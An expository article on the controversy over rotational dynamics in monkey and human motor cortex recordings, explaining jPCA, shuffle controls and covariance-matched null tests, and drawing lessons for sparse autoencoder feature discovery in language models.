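# Lessons from the rotational dynamics controversy for feature discovery in neural networks

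## Population recordings, sparse autoencoders and null tests

The rotational dynamics controversy is a dispute in neuroscience about how to interpret recordings of many neurons at once. It began in 2012, when *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, by Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, reported that the joint activity of neurons in motor cortex, a brain area that controls voluntary movement, rotates in an orderly way while a monkey reaches for a target. They interpreted the rotation as a sign of how the cortex generates movement. Critics answered that it could also come from the analysis, the task or simpler properties of the recordings. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face a similar difficulty. Many of them use sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of components. Some components look meaningful, and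 the researchers then have to find out whether that meaning comes from the model, the text it processed or the autoencoder.

In both fields, an algorithm searches data with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and returns a striking pattern, but nobody has a list of the true patterns in motor cortex or the true components of a language model to check it against. By contrast, anyone can count the errors of a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs, because people have labelled the photographs. Stavisky and colleagues (2019) also point out, in *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, that an experimenter can find many specific patterns by chance in a data set with enough complexity and dimensions.

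### The population state

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it emits per second. Spikes vary from one repetition of a movement to the next, so experimenters have the animal repeat the movement many times and average the results. They do this for each condition, or version of the task, such as a reach to one target along one path. This produces a three-way table with a firing rate for each neuron, moment and condition. One of the 2012 data sets held 118 neurons and 27 conditions. A table of that size has about 64,000 entries over the 200 milliseconds that Churchland and colleagues analysed in 10-millisecond steps. Averaging also lets researchers combine neurons recorded at different times in one table, as if they had been recorded simultaneously.

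The population state is the list of all recorded neurons' rates at one moment, treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three neurons that emit one, two and no spikes in a short interval, which puts the state at the point (1, 2, 0). The points from successive intervals form a path, and each condition has its own path. Nobody can draw a space with 118 axes, but distances and angles work there as they do in three dimensions.

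Researchers reduce the number of axes to look at the paths, most often with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the data vary most. Suppose two neurons' firing rates each have a variance of 10 and their covariance is 8, so they mostly rise and fall together. A plot of one rate against the other is a cloud stretched along the diagonal. The first principal component is that diagonal, the direction (1, 1)/√2, and the variance along it is 10 + 8 = 18. The second component is perpendicular to the first, and the variance along it is 10 − 8 = 2. The first component explains 18/20, or 90%, of the total variance, so one number per moment, proportional to the sum of the two rates, can replace both rates and keep most of the variation. For any number of neurons, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances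 along them.

Shuffling the rows of the table in time, while keeping each moment's rates together, would not change the directions PCA returns. Churchland and colleagues noted that PCA does not search for dimensions that matter to dynamics, and they added a further step to find rotations. A few components capture most of the activity, but this is not remarkable in itself. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, writes that it is probably to be expected given the narrow range of typical laboratory tasks, and that motor cortex activity has more dimensions when animals make a broad set of movements.

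### Two views of motor cortex

On the older view, a motor cortex neuron represents parameters of the movement, much as a neuron in visual cortex represents properties of an image. One neuron might fire most when the hand moves to the right. Churchland and colleagues write this representational view as

$$r_n(t) = f_n\big(\text{param}_1(t),\ \text{param}_2(t),\ \ldots\big)$$

where $r_n(t)$ is the firing rate of neuron $n$ at time $t$, the parameters are quantities such as hand velocity or target position, and $f_n$ is that neuron's tuning function. The difficulty is that many neurons fit no simple tuning function. Their rates rise and fall several times during one short reach. In the recordings that Churchland and Cunningham, in *A Dynamical Basis Set for Generating Reaches*, describe, the reach that drew the largest response from a neuron was typically a different one at different moments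 of the trial.

The alternative is that motor cortex is a dynamical system, in which the present state of the population determines how the state will change:

$$\dot{\mathbf{r}}(t) = f(\mathbf{r}(t)) + \mathbf{u}(t)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the state of the whole population, $\dot{\mathbf{r}}$ is its rate of change, and $\mathbf{u}$ is external input. Vyas and colleagues compare this to a pendulum, whose state is its position and velocity. Knowing both at release is enough to work out the rest of the swing, unless there is an input $\mathbf{u}$, such as a push from a finger. Without input, the dynamics are autonomous, meaning that every change follows from the state itself. Churchland and Cunningham propose that $f$ is the same for all reaching conditions, and that reaches differ because the cortex starts from different states, which are set while the animal prepares to move. On this view,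 a neuron can still seem tuned to direction, but only as a by-product.

The two equations predict different regularities in the three-way table. If neurons represent a few parameters with linear tuning, each neuron's responses are a weighted sum of a few patterns shared by all neurons. If linear autonomous dynamics generate the activity, each condition's responses are a weighted sum of a few patterns shared by all conditions, with weights set by the starting state. Seely and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles*, checked which description needed fewer patterns. The description across neurons needed fewer in every data set from primary visual cortex, and the description across conditions needed fewer in every data set from primary motor cortex.

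That comparison favours the dynamical view, and it uses more of the table than a plot of the paths does. A plot can mislead because tuning alone can produce rotation. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) simulated neurons tuned only to hand velocity, with a time lag between activity and movement that varied across neurons, and the simulated population also rotated. They too favoured the dynamical view, but only after a test that reassigned each neuron's data among the conditions.

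### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it turns every token into a vector of numbers. This vector, called the activation, is the counterpart of the population state in the brain. Researchers have much better access to activations, since they can read every number without noise, for any input, and change any of them.

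A natural first step is to ask what each unit responds to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that this works badly because single units tend to respond to several unrelated things. PCA cannot return more directions than the activation has dimensions, and a network may need more. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided each feature is active only rarely. A feature is a property that the network itself is said to represent, such as a token being part of a French sentence, though Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of the word.

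Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), demonstrated superposition in very small networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives their set-up as

$$\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{f}, \qquad \mathbf{f}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

The network compresses a list $\mathbf{f}$ of $M$ feature values into a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $N$ dimensions, where $N$ is smaller than $M$, and then estimates the list from $\mathbf{x}$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours in two dimensions. Let red, green and blue point in directions 120 degrees apart, with $\mathbf{b}$ at zero. If only red is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the negative readings, so the recovery is perfect. If red and green are both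 present at strength 1, each reads 0.5, so the network recovers the right colours at half strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the vectors sum to zero, and the mixture is indistinguishable from no colour at all. Superposition therefore works as long as features seldom occur together, and the networks in the toy models represented more features as the features became sparser.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations collected from the model under study. In its basic form, the encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

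$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity in $\mathbf{z}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Designers usually fix the length of the decoder's columns. Otherwise, training could shrink every $z_i$ and enlarge the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making $\mathbf{z}$ any sparser. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $\mathbf{z}$ for each token. Each entry and the decoder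 column it multiplies together form a latent, which researchers hope will match a feature.

The loss does not guarantee that they do. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, regardless of how the model later uses the activation. Sharkey and colleagues describe problems with both terms. An extremely large and sparse dictionary would have one latent per data point, which explains nothing. Sparsity can also favour odd divisions. For example, if one latent is active on the word "elephant" and another on words that begin with "e", the total activity falls when the second latent skips "elephant". The reconstructions are also imperfect. When researchers at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

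### Null hypotheses and surrogates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found locations in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a thousand tests on pure noise produce about fifty false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this episode to warn neural network researchers and proposes a general remedy.

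The remedy begins with a null hypothesis, a statement of what the data would be like if the claimed structure were absent. The researcher chooses a test statistic $T$, a single number that measures how strong the structure is, such as the share of variance that a rotation explains. Next comes surrogate data, artificial data that keep chosen properties of the real data and are otherwise random. The researcher makes $B$ surrogate data sets and runs the whole analysis on each of them. The whole analysis includes any step that searches for the best plane or the best latent, because a search turns up something even in noise. The p-value is then

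$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\,\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ comes from the real data and $T_b$ from surrogate number $b$. If 3 of 100 surrogates match or beat the real data, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, so twenty surrogates are just enough to get below 0.05. A small $p$ means that surrogates of this kind seldom show structure as strong as the real data do. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

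The result of a null test depends on the kind of surrogate data it uses. A shuffle control puts part of the data in random order and repeats the analysis. Shuffling each neuron's firing rates over time destroys any rotation, but it also destroys the smoothness with which the rates rise and fall. A real recording could then score higher than the surrogates on a test for rotation just because it is smoother. A matched null avoids this by keeping the simpler properties that researchers already know about.

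*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much the choice of null can matter in a language model. The experiment used a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a 2018 model. The probe did well against random guessing at every layer, but no layer stood out against 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a second task, naming each word's part of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The random copies probably do well because much of the answer lies in the identity of the words, which survives a pass through random layers. The trained model's other layers still contain that information, and the result only counts against the claim that training put it there.

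### Four claims about a pattern

A report that a method has found structure can carry up to four claims, which call for different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the structure is in the data, for example that the population state rotates in a certain plane, or that a certain latent becomes active on passages about law. Repeating the measurement on held-out conditions or text is usually enough to establish this.

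Matched nulls test the further claim that the structure exceeds what simpler properties predict. It is easy to conclude too much from a failed test. If surrogates with the same correlations between neurons rotate as strongly as the recording, the correlations account for the rotation, but they may themselves come from the circuit's wiring, and the animal may depend on them.

Whether the structure arises in the system studied is a separate question. A finger can guide a pendulum along the path it would follow by itself, and we can't tell from the path alone whether the pendulum was guided. Motor cortex receives signals from the senses and from other brain areas, so a rotation seen there could begin elsewhere. Similarly, structure found in a language model could come from the text or from the representation of single words, as with the parts of speech in BERT.

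The strongest claim is that the system uses the structure. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) separates a weak principle, that reducing dimensions is a convenient tool for making sense of recordings, from a strong one, that it shows how neural circuits actually compute. Many papers move from the weak to the strong without new evidence. Correlation with behaviour is not enough to establish the strong principle. The neuroscientist Mikio Aoi found that the size of a rotation in the frontal cortex of monkeys tracked features of a decision task, but remarked in the Simons Foundation's *Discoveries of Rotational Dynamics Add to Puzzle of Neural Computation* that this did not mean the rotation caused anything. Showing that the system uses a structure requires an intervention, and even interventions can mislead. Suppose two units both copy an input that is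 either on or off, and the output is on when at least one unit is on. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, which suggests that neither matters, but forcing one on while the input is off turns the output on, which shows that the unit does affect the output.

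## The 2012 finding that motor cortex activity rotates during reaching

Churchland and colleagues looked for rotation because many animals use rhythmic neural activity to produce movement. They began with two rhythmic movements. In one recording, 164 neurons in the isolated nervous system of a leech produced the pattern for swimming, in which the muscles contract about 1.5 times per second. The other recording came from the premotor cortex, an area next to primary motor cortex, in a monkey walking on a treadmill, whose arm swung about once per second. The population state rotated in both recordings, as the researchers largely expected, and they found no rotation when the monkey stood still. A reach has no such rhythm, since the hand goes to the target and stops, so they were surprised to find rotation during reaching.

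### The recordings

Four rhesus monkeys, labelled A, B, J and N, reached for targets on a vertical screen to earn juice. After a target appeared, the monkey had to wait for a go signal, so the researchers could separate activity before the reach from activity during it. They analysed only trials with a wait of more than 400 milliseconds. Monkeys A and B made straight reaches in seven directions, at two distances and two speeds, which gives 28 conditions. The target's colour indicated whether to reach fast or slowly. Monkeys J and N made both straight reaches and reaches that curved around barriers.

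The researchers assembled nine data sets with 27 to 108 conditions each. For seven, conventional electrodes recorded a total of 469 single neurons in primary motor cortex and the adjoining part of premotor cortex. The other two came from pairs of 96-electrode arrays in monkeys J and N, which recorded 146 and 218 units. Some units were single neurons, and others were small groups of neurons that the recordings could not separate.

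Averaging across trials can easily hide a short rotation if the trials differ from each other. The researchers collected an average of 810 trials per neuron, discarded the few in which the hand strayed from its usual path, and smoothed the firing rates with a Gaussian filter of 20 or 24 milliseconds. They analysed 200 milliseconds of activity, starting just before the rapid change in firing that precedes a movement.

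### The steps of jPCA

A rotation can lie at an angle to all the principal components, so Churchland and Cunningham designed jPCA to turn the axes until two of them span the plane of the strongest rotation. The data go through three preparatory steps before jPCA looks for rotation.

The preparation starts with soft normalisation, which divides each neuron's firing rates by their range plus a constant. This keeps a few very active neurons from dominating the result. With a constant of 5 spikes per second, a strongly responding neuron with a range of 100 ends up with a range of 0.95, and a weakly responding neuron with a range of 5 ends up with 0.5. Full normalisation would give both a range of 1 and so inflate the noise in the weaker one.

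The researchers then subtract the cross-condition mean, which is a neuron's average response over all conditions at each moment. If there are only two conditions, and a neuron fires at 30 spikes per second in one and 10 in the other, the values become +10 and −10. This removes whatever the neuron does in the same way for every reach and leaves only the differences between reaches. Churchland and colleagues considered this the more conservative choice. Without it, the method often found rotations that were similar for all conditions. The conditions then do not provide separate views of the process, so it is hard to distinguish dynamics from more trivial causes. Later software follows the same practice. In bantin's *jPCA for Neural Data Analysis in Python*, which closely mirrors the original code, the fitting function subtracts the mean itself. Critics later objected that this step can change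 the shape of the paths.

PCA then reduces the data from a hundred or more dimensions to six components, so any pattern jPCA returns must already be among the strongest in the data. Without this step, jPCA could find a rotation in dimensions that capture little of the activity. The six new axes that jPCA finds span exactly the same space as the six principal components.

What remains is a state $\mathbf{x}(t,c)$ of six numbers for each time $t$ and condition $c$. The researchers estimated its rate of change from the difference between neighbouring time points, and looked for a single matrix $M$ that predicts the change from the state:

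$$\dot{\mathbf{x}}(t,c) \approx M\,\mathbf{x}(t,c)$$

A data set with 27 conditions and 20 time points gives 27 × 19 = 513 pairs of a state and its change, and the same $M$ must fit them all. The equation is a linear version of the dynamical view from the previous section, without the input term. The researchers fitted it twice. In one fit, $M$ could be any 6 × 6 matrix, which has 36 free numbers. In the other, $M$ had to be skew-symmetric ($M^{T} = -M$). Such a matrix has zeros on its diagonal, and each entry below the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image above, so only 15 numbers are free.

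### Why a skew-symmetric matrix can only rotate

In two dimensions, the constraint leaves one free number, $\omega$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot{x}_1\\ \dot{x}_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -\omega\\ \omega & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\ x_2\end{pmatrix}$$

With $\omega$ positive, a positive $x_1$ pushes $x_2$ up, while a positive $x_2$ pushes $x_1$ down. A state at (1, 0) has the rate of change (0, $\omega$), which is at right angles to the line from the origin to the state. The same holds at every point, in any number of dimensions, as the squared distance from the origin shows:

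$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbf{x}^{T}M\mathbf{x} = 0$$

The quantity $\mathbf{x}^{T}M\mathbf{x}$ is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, $\mathbf{x}^{T}M^{T}\mathbf{x}$. When $M$ is skew-symmetric, $M^{T} = -M$, so the quantity also equals $-\mathbf{x}^{T}M\mathbf{x}$ and must be zero. The state therefore stays at a constant distance from the origin and can only rotate. Nemati, Linderman and Chen, in *A Probabilistic Modeling Approach for Uncovering Neural Population Rotational Dynamics*, reach the same conclusion from the solution of the equation, $\mathbf{x}(t) = e^{Mt}\mathbf{x}(0)$, because $e^{Mt}$ is an orthogonal matrix and so preserves lengths and angles.

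In six dimensions the motion splits into rotations in three perpendicular planes, each with its own speed. The eigenvalues of the matrix come in pairs, $+i\omega$ and $-i\omega$, and the size of $\omega$ is the rotation speed in radians per second. jPCA takes the pair with the largest $\omega$ and builds two real axes from its two complex eigenvectors. These axes span the first jPCA plane, where the rotation is fastest. Churchland and colleagues orient the axes so that the net rotation is anticlockwise, which makes the plots from different monkeys comparable.

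For the fast reaches of monkey B, the largest eigenvalue was 12.2 radians per second. Over the 200 milliseconds of the analysis, the state turns through

$$12.2 \times 0.2 = 2.44\ \text{radians} \approx 140^{\circ}$$

or a little less than half a circle. The speed corresponds to about 1.9 cycles per second. The whole response lasts longer than the analysed window, and the researchers put it at 1 to 1.5 cycles.

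In each 10-millisecond step, the state turns by 0.122 radians, or 7 degrees. The fit is slightly inexact because the difference between neighbouring points is a straight line rather than an arc. A state that followed the straight line would end the step 0.7% further from the origin. Nemati and colleagues avoid this error by fitting the rotation from one time point to the next directly, using polar decomposition, which separates a matrix into a rotation and a stretch.

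A skew-symmetric fit to almost any data has a largest eigenvalue, so jPCA returns a plane and a rotation speed even when the data don't rotate. Evidence of rotation therefore has to come from how much of the variance the plane captures, how well the skew-symmetric matrix fits the data, and whether the activity rotates in the same direction across conditions.

### The rotation in the recordings

The first plane held 28% of the variance on average, about as much as the second and third principal components together (29%). These are shares of the variance in the differences between reaches, not in all the activity, because the researchers had already removed the cross-condition mean. Most data sets had two or three planes with rotations at different frequencies, which together held 50 to 70% of the variance. The 28% is more informative than this total, because the three planes span the same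 space as the six principal components, so in data sets where all three have rotations, the total is just the variance that PCA had kept.

The neural state rotated in the same direction in every condition, including reaches to the left and right and reaches that curved clockwise and anticlockwise around a barrier. If the rotation had simply copied the path of the hand, its direction should have differed between the two kinds of curve. The state during preparation also predicted the subsequent movement reasonably well, since it set the point on the circle where the rotation began. This order was not apparent in single neurons, where the correlation between a neuron's preferences before and during movement averaged nearly zero.

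In monkeys A and B, which allowed a test of speed, the rotation was about a tenth slower during fast reaches than during slow ones, and the circle was larger. Most theories of motor cortex predict instead that neural activity should unfold faster when the movement is faster. The speed of rotation, measured by the largest eigenvalue, was 9.8 radians per second for slow reaches and 8.8 for fast ones in monkey A, and 13.5 and 12.2 in monkey B.

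### Tuned neurons and muscles

To find out whether activity would also rotate in a population that represents movement parameters, Churchland and colleagues simulated such a population for each data set. In their velocity model, each unit responded to the hand's horizontal and vertical velocity and to its speed. During preparation, the units responded to the end point and peak speed of the coming reach. The simulation used the monkeys' recorded movements and matched the recordings in number of neurons, firing rates, trial counts and spiking noise. Churchland and colleagues put the simulated data through every step of the analysis and found no consistent rotation with jPCA.

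In a straight reach, the velocity grows and shrinks along one line, and the simulated state does the same. In a curved reach, the velocity turns clockwise in some conditions and anticlockwise in others, and a single matrix cannot fit both.

Firing rates in the velocity model do not rise and fall repeatedly, as those of real neurons do. The researchers therefore built a second, complex-kinematic model, whose units responded to a weighted sum of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They took the weights from a published model, halved the position weight because position tended to dominate, and added jerk to make the responses more complex. The simulated rates now rose and fell repeatedly, but the population still did not rotate consistently. Rotation requires two patterns that stay about a quarter of a cycle apart, and a population can lack such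 a pair even when its single units rise and fall repeatedly.

These simulations rule out two particular models of tuning. In the complex-kinematic model, all units used the same four weights and differed only in preferred direction, so they all responded to a straight reach with the same timing. Michaels and colleagues later gave velocity-tuned units different time lags, and the population's activity rotated. Churchland and Cunningham acknowledge that a modified tuning model might produce rotations. Units tuned to position and velocity would produce part of a rotation, and units tuned to acceleration and jerk could extend it. But they doubt that such a model could match the recordings. Jerk during a movement of less than 150 milliseconds would fluctuate at about 10 cycles per second, whereas the recorded rotations ran at 1.5 to 2 cycles per second, and a representation of jerk or acceleration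 should speed up with the reach.

For a comparison with real data, the researchers made 61 recordings of electrical activity from six muscle groups in the shoulder, arm and trunk, with 6 to 12 recordings for each data set that had them. Muscle activity is smooth and rises and falls repeatedly, much like neural activity. The muscle population's paths often formed loops, but the flow in some conditions ran against the flow in others. A population with smooth, complex activity can therefore fail the test. The researchers found that the small number of muscles did not explain the failure.

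### The generator model

If neither the hand nor the muscles rotate, it is unclear how rotations would help with reaching. Churchland and colleagues proposed that rotations are building blocks for muscle activity. Their generator model has two rotations that swell and fade during the movement. For one data set from monkey J, the rotations ran at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second. Each rotation has two components, one lagging the other by a quarter of a cycle. The model adds the two lagging components together to approximate the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle. Across conditions, the frequencies stay the same and only the size and starting phase of each rotation change. In the model, the preparatory state sets both.

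The model reproduced the deltoid's activity with a correlation between 0.97 and 0.99 across data sets. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model fit five numbers (a size and a phase for each of two rotations, plus a constant offset) to a single short, smooth curve for each condition. The fit shows that rotations at fixed frequencies are sufficient to build a muscle command that itself has no rhythm, for reaches of very different speed and duration, but not that the cortex builds commands this way. Churchland and Cunningham point out that brief pulses of activity could also serve as building blocks.

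The researchers then simulated neurons whose rates were random mixtures of the model's components, with realistic spiking noise. jPCA recovered the rotations, so the method works on data known to contain them. The simulated neurons also resembled real ones in ways the researchers had not fitted. Their preferred reach changed during the trial, and their preferences during preparation only weakly predicted their preferences during movement.

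All of these populations can be compared by how much the fit suffers when $M$ has to be skew-symmetric. Any matrix is the sum of a skew-symmetric part, which rotates, and a symmetric part, which stretches or shrinks. The constrained fit discards the symmetric part. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the state's rate of change that a fit explains, and the ratio of the two values of $R^2$ is close to 1 if the linear dynamics are almost purely rotational. Churchland and Cunningham give these values for the first jPCA plane:

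| Population | $R^2$, any matrix | $R^2$, skew-symmetric | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of monkey J, 27 conditions | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Neurons of monkey J, 108 conditions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Generator model | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Muscles of monkey J | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Velocity model | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The neurons have almost the same ratio as a model that rotates by design, but they differ from it in overall fit, since even the best matrix leaves about a quarter of their variance unexplained. The ratio doesn't reflect this difference because it compares the rotation only with other linear dynamics.

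### The shuffle controls

Churchland and Cunningham themselves asked whether jPCA might find rotation in any smooth and complex data. The 2012 study addressed this with three shuffle controls. Pandarinath, Gilja and colleagues (2015) repeated the controls with data from people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and described each control in detail in *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements in people with ALS*.

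The two participants, T6 and T7, had electrode arrays in the hand area of motor cortex. They steered a cursor to one of eight targets by moving an index finger on a touchpad. T6 could still move her fingers well, while T7's movements covered less than a centimetre. The analysis used 250 milliseconds of activity from 39 electrodes in T6 and 78 in T7, each of which could pick up several neurons. In both participants, the population state rotated in the same direction for all eight targets. The first plane accounted for 61% of the variance for T6 and 27% for T7, compared with an average of 28% for the monkeys.

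The larger figure for T6 may not reflect a stronger rotation. Pandarinath and colleagues warn that a spurious rotation common to all conditions is more likely when there are fewer conditions. They had eight, while the monkey study had at least 27, so the shuffles mattered more in their study.

One control flips each electrode's movement activity upside down in a random half of the conditions, chosen separately for each electrode. The activity is flipped around its value at the start of the movement period, so it still joins smoothly to what came before. Each electrode's responses stay as smooth and complex as they were, but the flips destroy the coordination between electrodes. Suppose one electrode leads another by a quarter of a cycle in every condition. Flipping only one of them turns the lead into a lag and reverses the rotation, while flipping both or neither preserves its direction.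 After the shuffle, about half the conditions rotate each way. Across 300 such shuffles, rotation could explain a much smaller share of the changes in state, and the plot of an example shuffle no longer showed consistent rotation.

Another control flips the movement activity in all conditions and on all electrodes. Activity stays coordinated across electrodes during the movement, and each path still curves in its original direction, but the preparatory state no longer matches the phase of the rotation that follows. If a state $\mathbf{x}(t)$ circles the origin from a starting point $\mathbf{x}_0$, the flipped state $2\mathbf{x}_0 - \mathbf{x}(t)$ circles $2\mathbf{x}_0$ instead. Each condition then has its own centre, and a skew-symmetric matrix fits less well because it allows only one centre for all conditions.

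The remaining control attaches the movement activity of one condition to the preparatory activity of another, with the same exchange for all electrodes. The researchers shift the rates so that the two pieces join. Each movement keeps its internal pattern, including the coordination between electrodes, but starts from another condition's preparatory state. By chance, some conditions will get a starting state similar to their own, so a little of the original order can survive. Pandarinath and colleagues did not expect either this exchange or the flip of all conditions to remove the rotation entirely.

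The shuffles make it unlikely that jPCA finds strong rotation in every set of smooth, complex responses. They are a weaker test of whether simpler properties of the population are enough to produce it. Flipping half the conditions also destroys correlations between neurons, because signals from two electrodes that rose and fell together in every condition now move in opposite directions in about half of them. A real recording could therefore show stronger rotation than the shuffled data just because its neurons are correlated, and only a null matched for those correlations can rule that out.

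### Conclusions and open questions in 2012

Churchland and colleagues concluded that the rotation was much stronger and more consistent than chance or earlier models would predict. They took this as support for the dynamical view and described motor cortex as "an engine of movement that uses lawful dynamics". They did not claim that rotation accounts for everything in the data, and they thought the other components might help to start, stop, stabilize or correct a movement.

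The researchers also left open where the circuit is located. The neurons that produce the rotation might all lie within motor cortex, or they might form loops with the spinal cord and with structures beneath the cortex. The fitted matrix cannot show which is true, because it relates six weighted sums of firing rates, and many different circuits could give the same six sums. In the matrix, one pattern excites another that suppresses the first, but they said it was unclear whether the connections between neurons are arranged the same way.

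Signals from the moving arm could also shape the activity. Churchland and colleagues argued that such signals could not explain the first 150 milliseconds or so, when the hand has yet to move. The same reasoning applies to one participant in the human recordings, T7. His analysed activity ended about 550 milliseconds after the target appeared, and his finger began to move detectably at about 600. Feedback from the movement is therefore unlikely to have caused the rotation in his activity, but input from other brain areas, including those that respond to the sight of the target, remains a possible cause.

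## A test against surrogate data with the same correlations

The shuffle controls of 2012 left open whether correlations between neurons are enough to produce the rotations. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, addressed this problem for claims about neural populations in general. They argued that ordinary shuffles are often the wrong comparison and developed two ways to make surrogate data that keep the correlations of a real recording. Cunningham had helped design jPCA and write the 2012 study, so a failed test would have counted against his own result.

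They object that a shuffle removes too much. Neuroscientists knew three simpler properties of recordings long before anyone plotted population states: single neurons are tuned, so their rates differ systematically between conditions; rates change smoothly over time; and many neurons rise and fall together. A shuffle usually damages at least one of these properties along with the population pattern, so either loss could explain a difference between the recording and the shuffled data.

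Researchers had tried partial remedies, such as resampling short segments of activity instead of single time points, which keeps part of the smoothness. But Li (2018) notes in *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, a commentary on the new methods, that simple resampling could not separate these correlations from dynamics that go beyond them.

Michaels and colleagues had run into the same problem a year earlier. They compared 200 of their velocity-tuned neurons with time lags to 200 simulated neurons that followed the generator model, and both populations rotated. When they randomly reassigned the conditions within each neuron, the rotation disappeared from both, so the shuffle could not distinguish a population of tuned neurons from a real dynamical system.

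### Two artificial examples

Suppose that two neurons form a decaying oscillator, with a decay rate of 0.4 and a rotation rate of 2.5:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot{x}_1\\ \dot{x}_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.4 & -2.5\\ 2.5 & -0.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\ x_2\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries pull the state towards the origin, and the other two rotate it. The eigenvalues are $-0.4 \pm 2.5i$, so a full turn takes $2\pi/2.5 \approx 2.5$ units of time. In that time, the state's distance from the origin shrinks to $e^{-0.4 \times 2.5} \approx 0.37$ of its starting value.

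Linear dynamics fit these data perfectly because linear dynamics produced them. But the oscillator also makes the two rates smooth, and linear dynamics can fit surrogates fairly well if they keep this smoothness. An experimenter who compared the data only with an ordinary shuffle would underestimate how much of the fit comes from simpler properties such as smoothness.

However, a high score for the surrogates doesn't rule out that a dynamical system produced the data, since here the smoothness comes from the oscillator.

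An ordinary shuffle can also make simple tuning look like a discovery about the population. Suppose an experimenter presents stimuli of strength −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 to many neurons, and each neuron's rate rises or falls in proportion to the strength. Once each neuron's mean is subtracted, its responses are a multiple of the same five numbers, so the first principal component explains 100% of the variance. If the experimenter then shuffles the stimuli separately for each neuron, the neurons no longer share an order, and the variance spreads over the four dimensions that five numbers with a mean of zero can occupy, with about 25% in each.

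An experimenter who compared 100% with 25% might report that the population compresses the stimuli onto a single axis. That would be true, but it follows from linear tuning, and surrogates that keep the correlations between conditions would also have 100% of their variance on one axis.

### Repairing a shuffle

Michaels and colleagues repair a shuffle by restoring the lost correlations afterwards, in what they call a covariance-matched permutation test. The test first shuffles each neuron's responses across conditions, independently of the other neurons. It then picks a neuron at random, swaps two of its conditions, and keeps the swap only if the covariances between neurons become more like those in the original data. It repeats this, usually many thousands of times, until the similarity reaches 95%. Every response keeps its original firing rates and time course, including any lag.

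For the test statistic, Michaels and colleagues used the ratio of the skew-symmetric fit to the unconstrained fit, as in the previous section's table, but over all six principal components. The tuned neurons with time lags failed (p = 0.71). Their surrogates rotated about as strongly as they did, because the procedure preserves the lags that produced the rotation. The generator model passed (p < 0.001), and so did a recording from monkey N, one of the animals in the 2012 study. The recording's ratio was 0.77, which is 4.1 standard deviations above the surrogates' average. A more complicated tuning model, with position, acceleration and jerk as well as lags, failed by a smaller margin (p = 0.09).

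The test's designers acknowledge that it would miss a dynamical system that needed the same phase of rotation in every condition, because the surrogates would rotate too. The test also needs enough data. When Michaels and colleagues repeated it on subsets of the monkey's recording, it generally took more than 30 neurons and more than 8 conditions to reach significance. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) objected in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* that permuting the data can make jPCA miss rotations that are still there.

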